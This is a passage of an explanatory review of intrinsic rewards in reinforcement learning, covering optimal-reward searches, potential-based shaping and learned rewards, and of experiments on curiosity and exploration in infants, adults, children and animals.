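Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions that the agent could use, and $\langle A(r), E\rangle$ is the process that produces a history when the agent learns from $r$ in $E$. The set includes a fitness-based reward, which rewards the agent only for events that raise its fitness, so the best reward in the set can't do worse than this one. The question is whether another reward does better.

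The same problem arises in evolution, where fitness is reproductive success. An animal can't observe how many descendants it will have, so its brain has to reward things it can detect during its life, such as a full stomach. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) cites a related argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. A creature that fully understood cause and effect would do best by caring only about its number of descendants, but one without that understanding does better if it also values eating and sex.

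Evolution and learning also account for different facts. A reward that evolved over many generations can reflect what is true in most environments, such as that food keeps an animal alive, but each animal has to learn for itself where the food is.

### Practising before there is any food

Singh and colleagues tested the idea in a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms, with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the box stayed half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat the food during that step or lose it. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. Every meal added one to the agent's fitness.

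In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food in the first half of its life. It could open boxes throughout, but doing so was useless until step 10,000. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of the two boxes. They then compared the best of these with the best reward that depended only on eating:

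| Situation | Best reward | Best reward for eating alone |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Under the best reward, opening a box briefly reduced the penalty for being hungry, which was enough to make the agent practise. By the time food appeared at step 10,000, it had learned where the boxes were and how to open them, and it ate at a nearly constant rate from then on. The agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning at that point. It also tended to wait by one box, while the other agent ran back and forth between the two, which produced more food.

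The result depends on how the reward is balanced, because some rewards led agents to keep both boxes open even more often but not stop to eat. The researchers had let the reward depend on the state of the boxes partly so that it could encourage playing with them. The experiment therefore shows that a reward for play can help an agent later, but the idea of play did not come from the search alone.

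In another experiment from the 2010 paper, a simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three short corridors. Whenever it ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird could see a worm only when it was on the same square, and it planned as though its current observation told it everything relevant. It therefore expected to find food where it had found food before. Its reward was

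$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where $\phi_F$ is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. The weights $\beta_F$ and $\beta_c$ set how much each part counts. Repeating an action after one step earns no bonus, after two steps 0.5, and after a hundred steps 0.99.

Birds rewarded only for eating caught 1.1 worms over 10,000 steps, averaged across 200 environments, because they usually got stuck. Birds that moved at random averaged 60.5, and birds with the best reward weights, 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the bonus, averaged 408.7. Unlike the novelty bonuses in the Atari games, this bonus recovers when the agent stays away, which suits a world where the bird always has to look for the next worm.

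Barto and Richard Sutton's standard textbook on reinforcement learning advises designers to use the reward to specify what they want, not how to achieve it. Singh and colleagues still consider this good advice for people who choose rewards by hand, but their own rewards came from an extensive search that tested each one's effects.

### Making up for an agent's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that an agent can do better at the designer's goal when its reward is partly about something else, because the extra reward makes up for limits on what the agent can plan, remember or represent.

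They tested this by letting the bird see the worm but limiting how many steps ahead it could plan. From the most distant position, the bird needed to look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved randomly whatever the reward. A bird that planned at least eight steps ahead acted optimally when rewarded only for eating, so no other reward could improve on that. For birds with planning limits between these two, a bonus for actions they hadn't taken recently helped a great deal. In some cases it helped at least as much as planning two steps further.

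When the worm was hidden again, the best reward made up for only part of the bird's poor memory. In runs of 200,000 steps, the bird with that reward ate about once every 13 steps, while a bird that kept track of which corridors it had checked ate about once every 9.

The best reward also depends on what limits the agent. In a third experiment, the shortest route to the food went through a dark room where the agent couldn't tell two squares apart. An agent rewarded only for eating kept going in and out on the same side, because its world model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. It ate about 14 worms per 1,000 steps. The best reward included a large *penalty* for being where the world model was persistently wrong and a small bonus for actions the agent had rarely tried. With this reward, the agent walked around the room and ate about 90 per 1,000 steps.

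Pathak's and Burda's agents were rewarded for prediction error, but this agent did best when it was penalised for a form of it. Sorg compares the penalty to anxiety. An agent that can improve its world model may benefit from seeking out situations the model gets wrong, but an agent that can't should probably avoid them.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a separate reward, because it would already explore whenever exploring served the designer's goal. The planning experiment fits this conjecture, but they did not prove it in general. If they are right, curiosity bonuses would become less useful as agents get better at planning and learning, at least as a means to someone else's goal.

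An alternative to changing the reward is to improve the planner, for example by having it estimate how good a position is at the point where it stops looking ahead, as many game programs do. Sorg reports that adjusting the reward worked better than adding such estimates in several environments, including the board game Othello. However, finding the right reward also takes computation. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, calls the earlier results "weak mitigation" because they show only that helpful rewards exist.

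### When does a bonus change the final behaviour?

Sometimes a designer wants a bonus to speed up learning without changing what the agent ends up doing, but this is easy to get wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls a simulated bicycle that earned a reward for moving towards its goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near its starting point.

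Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which bonuses avoid this problem. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the usual discount, and $F$ now stands for the bonus instead of fitness. The potential-based shaping theorem says that adding such a bonus never changes which policies are optimal. It also says that no other kind of added bonus is safe in every environment. A designer who wants to use a different bonus has to know something about the particular environment.

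Suppose a cleaning robot has two states, kitchen and hall, and $\gamma = 0.9$. It earns 1 for each step it stays in the kitchen and nothing otherwise. Its best policy is to stay there, which is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. If the designer adds a bonus of 9 each time the robot enters the hall, going back and forth is worth $9/(1-0.81) \approx 47$, so the robot stops cleaning.

A potential of 10 for the hall and 0 for the kitchen gives the same bonus on entering, since $0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$. But returning to the kitchen now costs 10, which the discount reduces to 9, so a round trip gains nothing. Waiting in the hall costs 1 per step, which also adds up to 9 if the robot never leaves. From the kitchen, the bonuses therefore total 0 whatever the robot does, and its best policy is still to stay and clean. In general, for a bounded potential,

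$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential cancels against the next. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the robot can't change that.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that an agent given this kind of bonus learns in exactly the same way as one that gets no bonus but starts out expecting $\Phi(s)$ more from each state. Experience gradually corrects those initial expectations, so the influence of the bonus fades.

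Singh and colleagues give this as a reason why shaping can't replace their rewards. The effect of a shaping bonus for opening boxes might wear off before the food arrived. The bird's problem was worse, because when it was rewarded only for eating, the best plan it could make left it stuck. It needed a reward that permanently changed its behaviour. Shaping doesn't change which policy is best, which makes it safe but of little help to an agent that will never find that policy.

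### Bonuses for a learner that values information

Ng and colleagues' theorem covers bonuses that depend on the agent's current move. Most curiosity rewards also depend on what the agent has already seen. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, therefore extended the theory by treating the agent's whole history $h$ as part of its state. The value of being in situation $s$ with history $h$ then has two parts:

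$$V^*(s,h) = \underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{opportunity}} + \underbrace{V^*(s,h) - V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{information}}$$

where $h_0$ is the history before the agent has learned anything. The value of opportunity is how good the situation would look to an agent with only its initial beliefs. The value of information is how much more reward the agent can expect because of what it has learned. A caterpillar that checks a neighbouring bush gives up some food on the way, but may find a better source. Even if the bush is empty, it now knows where to stay.

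This explains the noisy-TV problem. Static provides a lot of information in the everyday sense, but none of it helps the agent earn more reward, so its value is zero. Penalising surprise is the opposite of a prediction-error reward. It makes sense where unpredictable places are dangerous, but in a safe world it can leave an agent staring at a wall.

Lidayan and colleagues then proved two results about bonuses of the form $\gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$, where the potential $\phi$ can depend on everything the agent has experienced. The first concerns programs that learn how to learn by adjusting a learning strategy over many problems. For these programs, these bonuses never change which strategy is best, and no other kind can guarantee this.

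One test of the result used two slot machines that paid out 10% and 90% of the time. The agent had ten pulls and didn't know which machine was which. The researchers counted how often it pulled the first machine to pay out. When they used this count as a potential, the agent learned a good strategy sooner. When they used it directly as a reward, the agent learned to stay with that machine, even if it was the worse one.

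The second result, for ordinary reinforcement learning, is that if the potential has an upper limit and never falls, the best behaviour under the combined reward eventually comes arbitrarily close to the best behaviour for the original reward. This is because such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, which leaves almost no bonus to gain. The number of different levers an agent has tried is one such potential. In a test with 100 levers, only one of which paid out, this potential led the agent to try more levers and then settle on the right one. With a bonus for varied behaviour instead, the agent kept switching between the right lever and useless ones.

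A task called Mountain Car shows that safety isn't enough. The car is too weak to drive straight out of a valley, so it has to gain momentum by first going up the opposite slope. The researchers tried three bonuses based on its distance from the bottom:

- When they rewarded distance directly, the car learned to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the bonus.
- When they used distance as an ordinary potential, the final behaviour was safe but learning was no faster, perhaps because the car lost its bonus whenever it rolled back.
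- When they used a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far, the car learned faster and still reached the goal.

Prediction error can go up and down, so it doesn't meet the condition. Lidayan and colleagues suggest replacing it with two potentials. One is the error of a fixed model, which encourages the agent to visit unfamiliar states. The other is the best accuracy that the agent's own model has reached on a fixed set of examples. An agent couldn't keep raising either one by watching static. But someone has to convert each reward by hand, and the guarantee covers only the best behaviour under the reward, which a limited agent may never reach.

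### Learning the reward itself

Trying 54,000 rewards one by one is feasible in a small grid but not in a complicated world. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, instead trained a neural network to produce the reward. At each step, the network takes in everything that has happened in the agent's lifetime so far and outputs a number as the reward. The agent starts each lifetime knowing nothing and learns only from this reward. The program then calculates how a small change to the network would have altered the agent's learning, and adjusts the network to increase the extrinsic reward the agent collects over its lifetime.

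In one test, the agent had 200 attempts to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place throughout its life. The learned reward encouraged it to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to go straight there every time. A count-based bonus and Pathak's curiosity module both kept encouraging exploration after the goal was found. Nobody had programmed the network to reward curiosity. It learned to reward exploration only until the agent found the goal, because every lifetime had exactly one hidden goal.

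In another test, two objects swapped their rewards every 250 attempts. The learned reward began to discourage the agent from choosing its preferred object a few attempts before each swap, so the agent adapted quickly. This helps only when changes come on a regular schedule.

The learned rewards also worked for new agents that had reversed controls, could move diagonally, or used a different learning method. A policy learned with the original controls did badly when they were reversed, because it specified actions rather than a goal. But with the original controls, passing on a whole learning strategy worked better than passing on a learned reward, since agents that received the strategy could already move around. All these worlds were small grids, so the results show that a reward can store this kind of knowledge, but not that it is usually the best place for it.

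### Which reward do people have?

These experiments make it plausible that evolution gave us rewards for play and exploration, but they don't show which ones. In another experiment from 2009, Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards for an agent that needed water in order to eat, although drinking added nothing to its fitness. Many did better than any reward based on eating alone, and all of those penalised thirst. The evolutionary argument therefore narrowed the options but left many candidates, and natural selection can favour a reward that works better than its rivals even if it isn't the best one possible.

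The best reward also depends on the agent's limits, the worlds it lives in, and the rewards it could have been given. The researchers chose all three in their simulations, but we know none of them precisely for our ancestors. Small differences can matter a lot. For example, the bird needed a bonus for neglected actions, while the agent near the dark room needed a penalty for poor predictions. So someone could explain almost any form of curiosity by imagining an ancestral environment where it would have been useful.

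Singh and colleagues set out to explain why evolution would make activities like play rewarding, and their simulations are good evidence on that question. Defining human values in terms of an optimal reward would require knowing much more. The formulas for novelty, information gain and learning progress make different predictions about what a person will look at or practise next, so experiments on people can help to choose between them.

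## Do people and animals explore as the models predict?

To test the formulas on people, researchers need choices for which the formulas predict different behavior. Such choices are hard to find because a new toy, for example, is usually surprising and instructive as well.

### Infants and the middle level

Dember, Earl and Berlyne thought that interest peaks at a middle level of complexity, but they could not measure complexity independently of people's interest. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, found a way to do so. They showed 42 infants, aged seven and eight months, animations of a box that repeatedly opened and closed. The probability that there was a toy inside when the box opened varied from one animation to the next. Each animation had a new toy and ended when the infant looked away for one second.

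The researchers calculated how surprising each event would be to an ideal observer who simply kept count:

$$p_i = \frac{n_i + 1}{N + K}, \qquad \text{complexity} = -\log_2 p_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of times event $i$ has happened so far, $N$ is the number of events so far, and $K$ is the number of possible events. If the toy has appeared four times out of four, a fifth appearance has a probability of 5/6 and a complexity of 0.26 bits. An empty box has a probability of 1/6 and a complexity of 2.6 bits. The infants were most likely to look away from very simple and very complex events. They were most likely to keep watching at about 1.25 bits, a probability of 42%.

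This first effect was small. Infants were 5% more likely to look away when the squared distance between an event's complexity and the average rose by one standard deviation (p = 0.049). In a second experiment, 30 infants watched toys pop out of three boxes, and the corresponding increase was 43% when the ideal observer also tracked which toy tended to follow which. The analysis did not account for differences between individual infants, so it may overstate the certainty of the results. Still, both experiments found the same curve, which is good evidence that infants prefer a middle level of complexity.

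Infants might prefer events of moderate difficulty because they have a preferred amount of surprise, or because they are seeking learning progress, which is often highest for such events. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need an activity that stays difficult but offers nothing to learn.

### Following one's own progress

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) included such an activity in an online game for 382 adults. In each round, the player saw a member of one of four monster families, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned the answer. In the easiest family, a single visible feature determined the food. The second family also had an irrelevant feature, and in the third the food depended on two features together. In the fourth, the program chose the food at random. After 15 compulsory rounds with each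 family, players chose which family to play with for 250 more rounds. They received a flat fee of one dollar.

The researchers told 196 players to learn as much as they could because there would be a test, and told the other 186 to play as they wished. The players expecting a test spent 37% of their time on the random family, more than on any other. Those without a test spent 23% of their time there and 33% on the easiest family. The instruction to learn therefore led people to spend more time on something they could not learn, but it still helped overall. Excluding 17 players who mastered nothing, 88 of 188 players in the test group mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of 177 in the other group.

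Ten and colleagues then gave each family $i$ a score at round $t$ and assumed that players tended to pick families with higher scores:

$$U_{i,t} = w_{PC}\,PC_{i,t} + w_{LP}\,LP_{i,t}$$

$PC$ is the share of correct guesses in the player's last 15 rounds with that family, and $LP$ is learning progress, the change in that share between the earlier and later parts of those rounds. The researchers estimated the weights $w_{PC}$ and $w_{LP}$ separately for each player. After a penalty for the extra weight, the model with both terms fit about 70% of players in the test group and 74% in the other group better than a model with only one term.

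Learning progress therefore helps to predict people's choices, but most people don't necessarily seek it. The average normalised weight on progress was only about 0.07, with a standard deviation of about 0.63, so many players probably tended to avoid families in which their results were changing. Among players guided mainly by progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those guided mainly by a preference for difficulty. But quick learners also have more progress to follow, so following progress may not explain the whole difference.

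An earlier experiment with 64 games found no link between people's choices and the progress they reported making. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, suspected that people are poor at reporting their own progress, so they calculated progress instead of asking about it. They had 55 adults guess where three cartoon characters would reappear from behind a long hedge. One character's hiding places were widely scattered around a spot that rarely moved. Another hid close to a spot that moved often. The third was in between. Players could switch characters whenever they liked and earned nothing for a good guess.

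The researchers used a model of the player's learning to calculate progress from one guess to the next. Players were more likely to leave a character when progress was low (p = 0.005). When choosing the next character, they favoured less familiar ones and those for which the model predicted more progress. However, the time since the last switch, a proxy for random switching, predicted leaving much more strongly than progress did.

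Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the usual formula for progress may be a poor guide to exploration. They propose counting both increases and decreases in error as progress, much as SAGG-RIAC does with competence. Under this measure, if a character suddenly moved to a new part of the hedge, the jump in the player's errors would be a reason to stay. They call for new experiments to distinguish between the different versions.

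### Novelty when there is money to find

A person guided by learning progress should eventually lose interest in randomness. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*. They had 57 adults move through an environment of 61 images by clicking one of three disks below each image. Six images formed a path to a goal, and two were traps that delayed the player. Another 50 made up a random part, where two of the disks led to another of the 50 at random and the third always led out.

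Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers had made two of them practically impossible to reach and assigned the value of the third at random. Some people therefore found the best prize at once, while others had reason to believe there was still a better one to find.

People who found a less valuable goal searched for longer afterwards and spent a larger share of their time in the random part (the correlation between that share and the goal's value was about −0.5). In the 2-franc group, searches showed no sign of getting shorter over the remaining attempts. A learner seeking information gain would have lost interest once it had learned how the random part behaved. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random part, though they had nothing more to win. They don't seem to have been lost,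 because 30 of the 57 participants could later draw the whole path from the traps to the last image before the goal.

The researchers fitted four versions of a learning program to the clicks. Three had intrinsic rewards for novelty, information gain and surprise respectively, and the fourth had none. The novelty version described most participants best, followed by the information gain version. It correctly predicted more than 40% of clicks on the first attempt and more than 60% on the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. But the program had about 30 adjustable settings, and Modirshanechi and colleagues present it as a summary of the data that may not reflect how people think.

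Many participants also had a good reason to visit the random part, since two goals were missing and its 50 images were barely explored. *Novelty is not surprise* describes a similar experiment without randomness, in which novelty also explained exploration best. It points out that visiting unfamiliar places is a natural way to find a reward that people know exists, and that people asked to draw an accurate map might do better to seek uncertainty. The novelty result may therefore reflect searching more than curiosity. The 4-franc group is the best evidence against this reading, but it had only 17 members, and only some of them kept exploring.

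Other evidence suggests that people pursue novelty too far. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* describes an experiment by Samuel Gershman and Yael Niv in which people chose a new option on more than 40% of trials, even though their experience suggested that it would give a reward 20% of the time and the familiar one 50%.

Modirshanechi and colleagues stress that their participants brought up a new picture with each click, as when someone changes channels or scrolls through social media, rather than passively watching static. The setup resembles the television in a maze that trapped Burda's agents once they could control it. People may be good at ignoring noise but still be vulnerable to randomness they can produce themselves.

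### Which scenes look interesting?

Choices can be hard to interpret because someone may go through a dull place to reach a better one. Martinez, Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Modeling Physical Intrinsic Motivation*, avoided this problem by asking 1,800 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how interesting they found videos of simulated objects colliding, falling, rolling or draping over one another. About 32 people rated each video. They also trained a neural network to predict how the objects would move and used it to calculate several intrinsic rewards for each video.

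Prediction error was the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.36, so it accounted for about 13% of the variation in the average ratings. The raters agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.935 between the average ratings from one half of them and those from the other half, so prediction error missed much of their shared taste. Adding the number of collisions improved the predictions more than adding any other measure, which suggests that people also enjoy watching things collide.

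The correlation with learning progress switched between positive and negative depending on how long the network had trained. This is weak evidence about whether people seek progress, because an adult watching dominoes fall has decades of experience with falling objects, so the network's progress on a video may be unrelated to the viewer's.

### Adults, children and software in one game

Empowerment is hard to test in these experiments because they gave people little to control. Franziska Brändle and colleagues (2023) used Little Alchemy, a game in which players combine elements to make new ones. According to Lidayan and colleagues, adults preferred to create elements that opened up more combinations later. This fits empowerment, which here means how many things the player could make next. But someone who only wanted to see as many new objects as possible would have a similar reason to make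 those elements first.

Crafter, the Minecraft-like game that Lidayan and colleagues used, offers more kinds of activity. Players find food, fight monsters and make tools, and some achievements depend on others. A player needs wood to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to mine coal. The researchers let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play for up to 20 minutes, without a goal or a visible score. They measured each player's exploration mainly by the number of achievements and how much of the map the player covered. Adults averaged more than 2,700 actions and children more than 1,300.

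The team also trained three kinds of learning agent, 13 of each, for a million steps per agent. APT earned rewards for entropy, here meaning the variety of states it visited. NovelD earned rewards for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory. The third kind earned rewards for the achievements themselves. Adults scored higher than APT and NovelD on every measure of exploration. NovelD did about as well as the children, except that it covered less of the map.

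This comparison shows how far beginner agents got in a million steps with these two rewards, not what AI could do in such a game in 2026. The agents were small, used a learning method from 2018 and started with no knowledge of the world, whereas most of the children and just over half of the adults had played Minecraft. The researchers also left out an agent rewarded for empowerment, because empowerment would have taken too much computation to calculate.

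Lidayan and colleagues then calculated entropy, information gain and empowerment from each player's record. Their measure of total information was the sum of $\log(1 + N_{s,a})$, where $N_{s,a}$ is how often the player had tried action $a$ in state $s$. If the logarithm is in base 2, the first try adds 1 bit and the second adds 0.58, whether or not anything happens. They calculated empowerment from the results the player had seen, treating untried actions as having unpredictable results, and added it up over all states.

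In the final version of their paper, published in November 2026, Lidayan and colleagues found that adults with higher achievement scores also had higher entropy, empowerment and information gain. Children's scores rose with entropy and empowerment but had no clear link with information gain. The researchers suggest that children tried many actions that did nothing, which earned them information gain but no achievements. In their 2025 preprint, they had reported that information gain was unrelated to people's scores in general, which no longer holds for adults.

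The correlations don't establish that people explore because they want variety and control, partly because the measures overlap with the scores. The researchers defined a state partly by what the player was carrying. Anyone who made a pickaxe therefore entered a new state, which tended to raise entropy, and could then do new things, which tended to raise empowerment. Someone who only wanted to make tools would have scored highly on both. Skill or enthusiasm could also have raised the measures and the scores together.

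The agents show how misleading such an inference can be, because we know what each was trained to maximise and could easily get it wrong if we relied on their entropy and empowerment totals. APT agents were rewarded for entropy but ended up with less of it than agents rewarded for achievements, possibly because APT calculated variety from more detailed information about the screen than the researchers used in their analysis. NovelD agents ended up with more empowerment than the children, though they weren't rewarded for it.

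A better test would give players choices where the objectives conflict, such as between an unfamiliar cave with little to do and a familiar workshop with many useful tools. Researchers could then fit each model to individual choices, as Ten and Modirshanechi did, instead of comparing totals at the end.

In the recordings of players talking to themselves, ten children spoke enough to analyse. Those who more often stated goals, such as "I need meat!", reached more achievements per life (a correlation of 0.80). Asking questions had no such link. This fits the idea that self-chosen goals help exploration, but the sample is very small, and keener players may simply have stated more goals.

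### Novelty and habits in other animals

Jaegle, Mehrpour and Rust (2019) report in *Visual novelty, curiosity, and intrinsic reward in machine learning and the brain* that researchers have observed a preference for novelty in more than 100 species, from reptiles to monkeys. Neurons in the part of the monkey brain that helps recognise objects respond less strongly to an image the monkey has already seen, and this effect can last for hours. Jaegle and colleagues compare the effect to the pseudo-counts in Atari agents, because both give a graded measure of how familiar an image is. The recordings show that the brain registers novelty, but the animals' behaviour is more direct evidence of whether novelty is rewarding.

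*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, October 2026) compared many more intrinsic rewards than the human studies had. The researchers trained a simulated fruit fly with each of 20 rewards, including versions of novelty, prediction error, learning progress and empowerment. Ten times a second, the fly chose one of seven behaviours: walking forward, turning gently or sharply to either side, stopping or grooming. After each simulated fly had made 50 million choices, they compared it with nine real flies that had walked on a floating ball in the dark with their heads held still.

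In an earlier experiment, activity in one region of the real flies' brains weakly predicted which way they would turn 8 to 15 seconds later. In Kutscher and colleagues' analysis, this activity predicted the direction correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the fly's recent movement alone. Nine of the 20 rewards produced simulated flies that never turned or turned in only one direction.

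Of the 20 rewards, DIAYN's gave the best overall match:

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s, z)$$

The first term is higher when an observer network can identify the agent's skill $z$ from state $s$. The second is higher when the actions $a$ within that skill are less predictable. The simulated fly's internal activity predicted its turns 82.1% of the time and its movement 74.7%. Both figures were higher than those for the real flies, but their ratio was the same. The simulated fly's skills also differed in how strongly they favoured left or right turns, much as individual flies do.

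This last result is less surprising than it seems, because DIAYN trains an agent to develop distinct habits, and the researchers compared nine of these habits with nine flies. They report that another skill-learning method and an untrained DIAYN agent, tested in the same way, produced much narrower ranges of turning. This shows that the training mattered, but flies might still differ because of their genes or development rather than because their brains pursue anything like DIAYN's reward. A fly held in place in the dark also has very little to discover, so the experiment is a better test of how flies move when left alone than of what they are curious about.

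Animals may also enjoy variety that teaches them nothing. Kutscher and colleagues cite experiments in which mice still preferred highly variable sights or sounds after becoming familiar with them, sometimes more strongly than before. Learning progress cannot easily explain this.

### Does the best objective depend on the environment?

People followed learning progress in one of these experiments and novelty in another, but both findings could be right because the researchers did not compare the same models. Ten and colleagues left familiarity out of their main model because it depends on the player's earlier choices. Modirshanechi and colleagues tested information gain and expected their result to apply to learning progress too, but they did not test the kind of progress that Ten's team measured.

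Dubey and Griffiths (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, offer a deeper explanation. They propose that people are curious about whatever will most improve their ability to respond well in the future, and that this depends on the environment. A simple version of the argument supposes that a person will need to respond to something with probability $p$ and that, after $h$ encounters with it, they know the right response with probability $1 - e^{-h}$. The benefit of a little more experience is then proportional to

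$$p\,e^{-h}$$

If $p$ does not depend on past encounters, the benefit is highest at $h = 0$, so the person should look for something new. If things that came up often are more likely to come up again, $p$ increases with $h$. When $p$ is proportional to $h$, the benefit is proportional to $h\,e^{-h}$, which peaks at $h = 1$, when the person already knows the right response 63% of the time. For example, a student whose exam draws words at random from a dictionary should study words they have never seen, while someone who has just moved abroad should concentrate on words they keep hearing and only half understand.

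Dubey and Griffiths tested this and found that the relationship between curiosity and confidence changed with the environment, as they had predicted. Their fuller account, *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity Through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* (2020), treats earlier theories as special cases. It would explain why curiosity about trivia questions peaked near 50% confidence, if people expect to come across familiar topics again. It also fits the infant results reasonably well, because an event that had happened often in an animation was likely to happen again.

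The theory explains only part of what happened in the random environment. Every image there was equally likely to come next, whatever came before, which should favour novelty. But the same disk always led out, so people gained little from learning about each image, and those who had already won 4 francs had even less to gain. Perhaps human curiosity is suited to ordinary life, where unfamiliar places often turn out to be useful, rather than to the environment the experimenters controlled.

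The monster game is a harder case. A test on all the families gave players a reason to work on the ones they knew least, which may be why they chose the random family so often. But practice could not improve their guesses there, so another round had no benefit. Players couldn't know this in advance. They had to estimate whether they were learning, and recent progress is an easy way to do that. The two theories may therefore be compatible. Dubey and Griffiths' theory may describe what is worth learning, while learning progress helps people notice when they have stopped learning it.

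The theory explains less well why people enjoy watching a crash or controlling something they already understand. Like evolutionary explanations of curiosity, it can also be made to fit many results after the fact. To prevent this, researchers would need to control what participants expect to encounter again, or at least ask them what they expect.

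## What do these reward signals leave out of human curiosity?

Most of the experiments on people had them choose between whole activities, such as playing with one monster family or another. Everyday curiosity is often about a single question. Someone reading a detective story wants to know who the murderer is, and that curiosity ends when the book reveals it. Berlyne counted only this kind of exploration as curiosity, but a reward for novelty or surprise has no term that represents a particular question.

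### Wanting to know one thing

In *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) reviewed what psychologists know about specific curiosity and picked out five properties that they want machines to share. They start from the philosopher Ilhan Inan's idea of an "inostensible concept", which is roughly something you know that you don't know. In a G. K. Chesterton story, for example, the reader learns of a dark splash on a white wall. Because the reader knows what walls and splashes are, they can form the concept "how the splash got there" without knowing the answer (someone threw soup). The situation that makes a person curious therefore can't be the one that satisfies their curiosity.

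A curious person reading the story goes looking for the answer. Ady and colleagues call this directedness. In one experiment, more people took the stairs when a sign by the lift asked a trivia question and said the answer was in the stairwell. Now suppose a robot reads the same story and earns the usual novelty bonus, $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times it has read a page. The robot gets this bonus only after it has seen a page, so the bonus can't direct it to the page that explains the splash. At best, the robot will return to pages it has rarely read and come across the answer from there.

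A person's curiosity also ends as soon as they have the answer ("cessation when satisfied"). But the robot earns 1 for first reading the page with the soup, 0.71 for the second reading, and 0.58 for the third. This slow decline helps an agent estimate averages, but a reader needs the answer only once. Information gain is closer to human curiosity here, because if one reading settles the question, a second changes no beliefs and earns nothing.

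Although unanswered questions can be frustrating, people also seek out things that will make them curious, such as mystery novels and puzzles. Ady and colleagues call this voluntary exposure. A reader who enjoyed one book goes back to the same bookshop for another, but under the novelty bonus, the shop would become less attractive with each visit. Learning progress comes closer to matching this behavior, because an activity keeps its appeal for as long as the learner keeps improving at it.

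Learning progress also partly captures coherent long-term learning, the tendency of curiosity to build on what a person already knows and likes. Answering a question can increase a person's interest in the subject. In one experiment, people who watched a gift card emerge slowly from an envelope later liked the shop it was for more than people who saw the whole card at once. The novelty bonus ignores such connections, so in a murder mystery it gives an unread page about wallpaper the same reward as an unread page about the murder.

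The remaining property is transience, meaning that a distraction can end a person's curiosity before they find an answer. Russell Golman and colleagues gave people puzzles and offered them the solutions either immediately or 24 hours later. Those who got the immediate offer were more willing to do a tedious extra task for the solutions. By contrast, the novelty bonus for an unread page is the same after a day's interruption. Ady and colleagues see transience as useful because looking for an answer takes up so much attention that a person needs some way to stop.

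The evidence for these properties is uneven. Ady and colleagues found little research that directly tests whether curiosity stops once someone has the answer. One study found that curiosity about one trivia question carried over to the next, whether or not people had learned the first answer. Ady and colleagues reply that this is new curiosity about a different question. That may be right, but it makes the property hard to test, since any curiosity that remains after an answer could count as curiosity about something else.

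People who build these models can answer that a novelty bonus is meant to make an agent explore new territory, not to describe a reader's curiosity. Ady and colleagues accept that specific curiosity has a different purpose, and they list methods that supply some of what is missing. Some agents plan a route to events they expect to be novel, and the Go-Explore family of programs returns to a promising state before exploring further. Other agents learn "options", short routines that end when the agent reaches a goal or has tried for too long, much as curiosity ends with an answer or a distraction.

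Ady and colleagues also built an agent with three of the five properties. In a small grid world, it learned to seek out places that made it curious, like the reader who returns to the bookshop. However, they wrote the rule it used to recognise that it did not know something, and recognising this may be the hardest part of the problem. A language model can now put a question into words, but it would still need to notice by itself which question is worth pursuing.

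### When payment weakens interest

In self-determination theory, autonomy and relatedness are needs as basic as competence. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019), in *Beyond Reinforcement*, explain that autonomy includes acting in accord with one's own values, and that relatedness includes both caring for others and being cared for by them. The theory holds that all three needs are universal and that people suffer when they go unmet.

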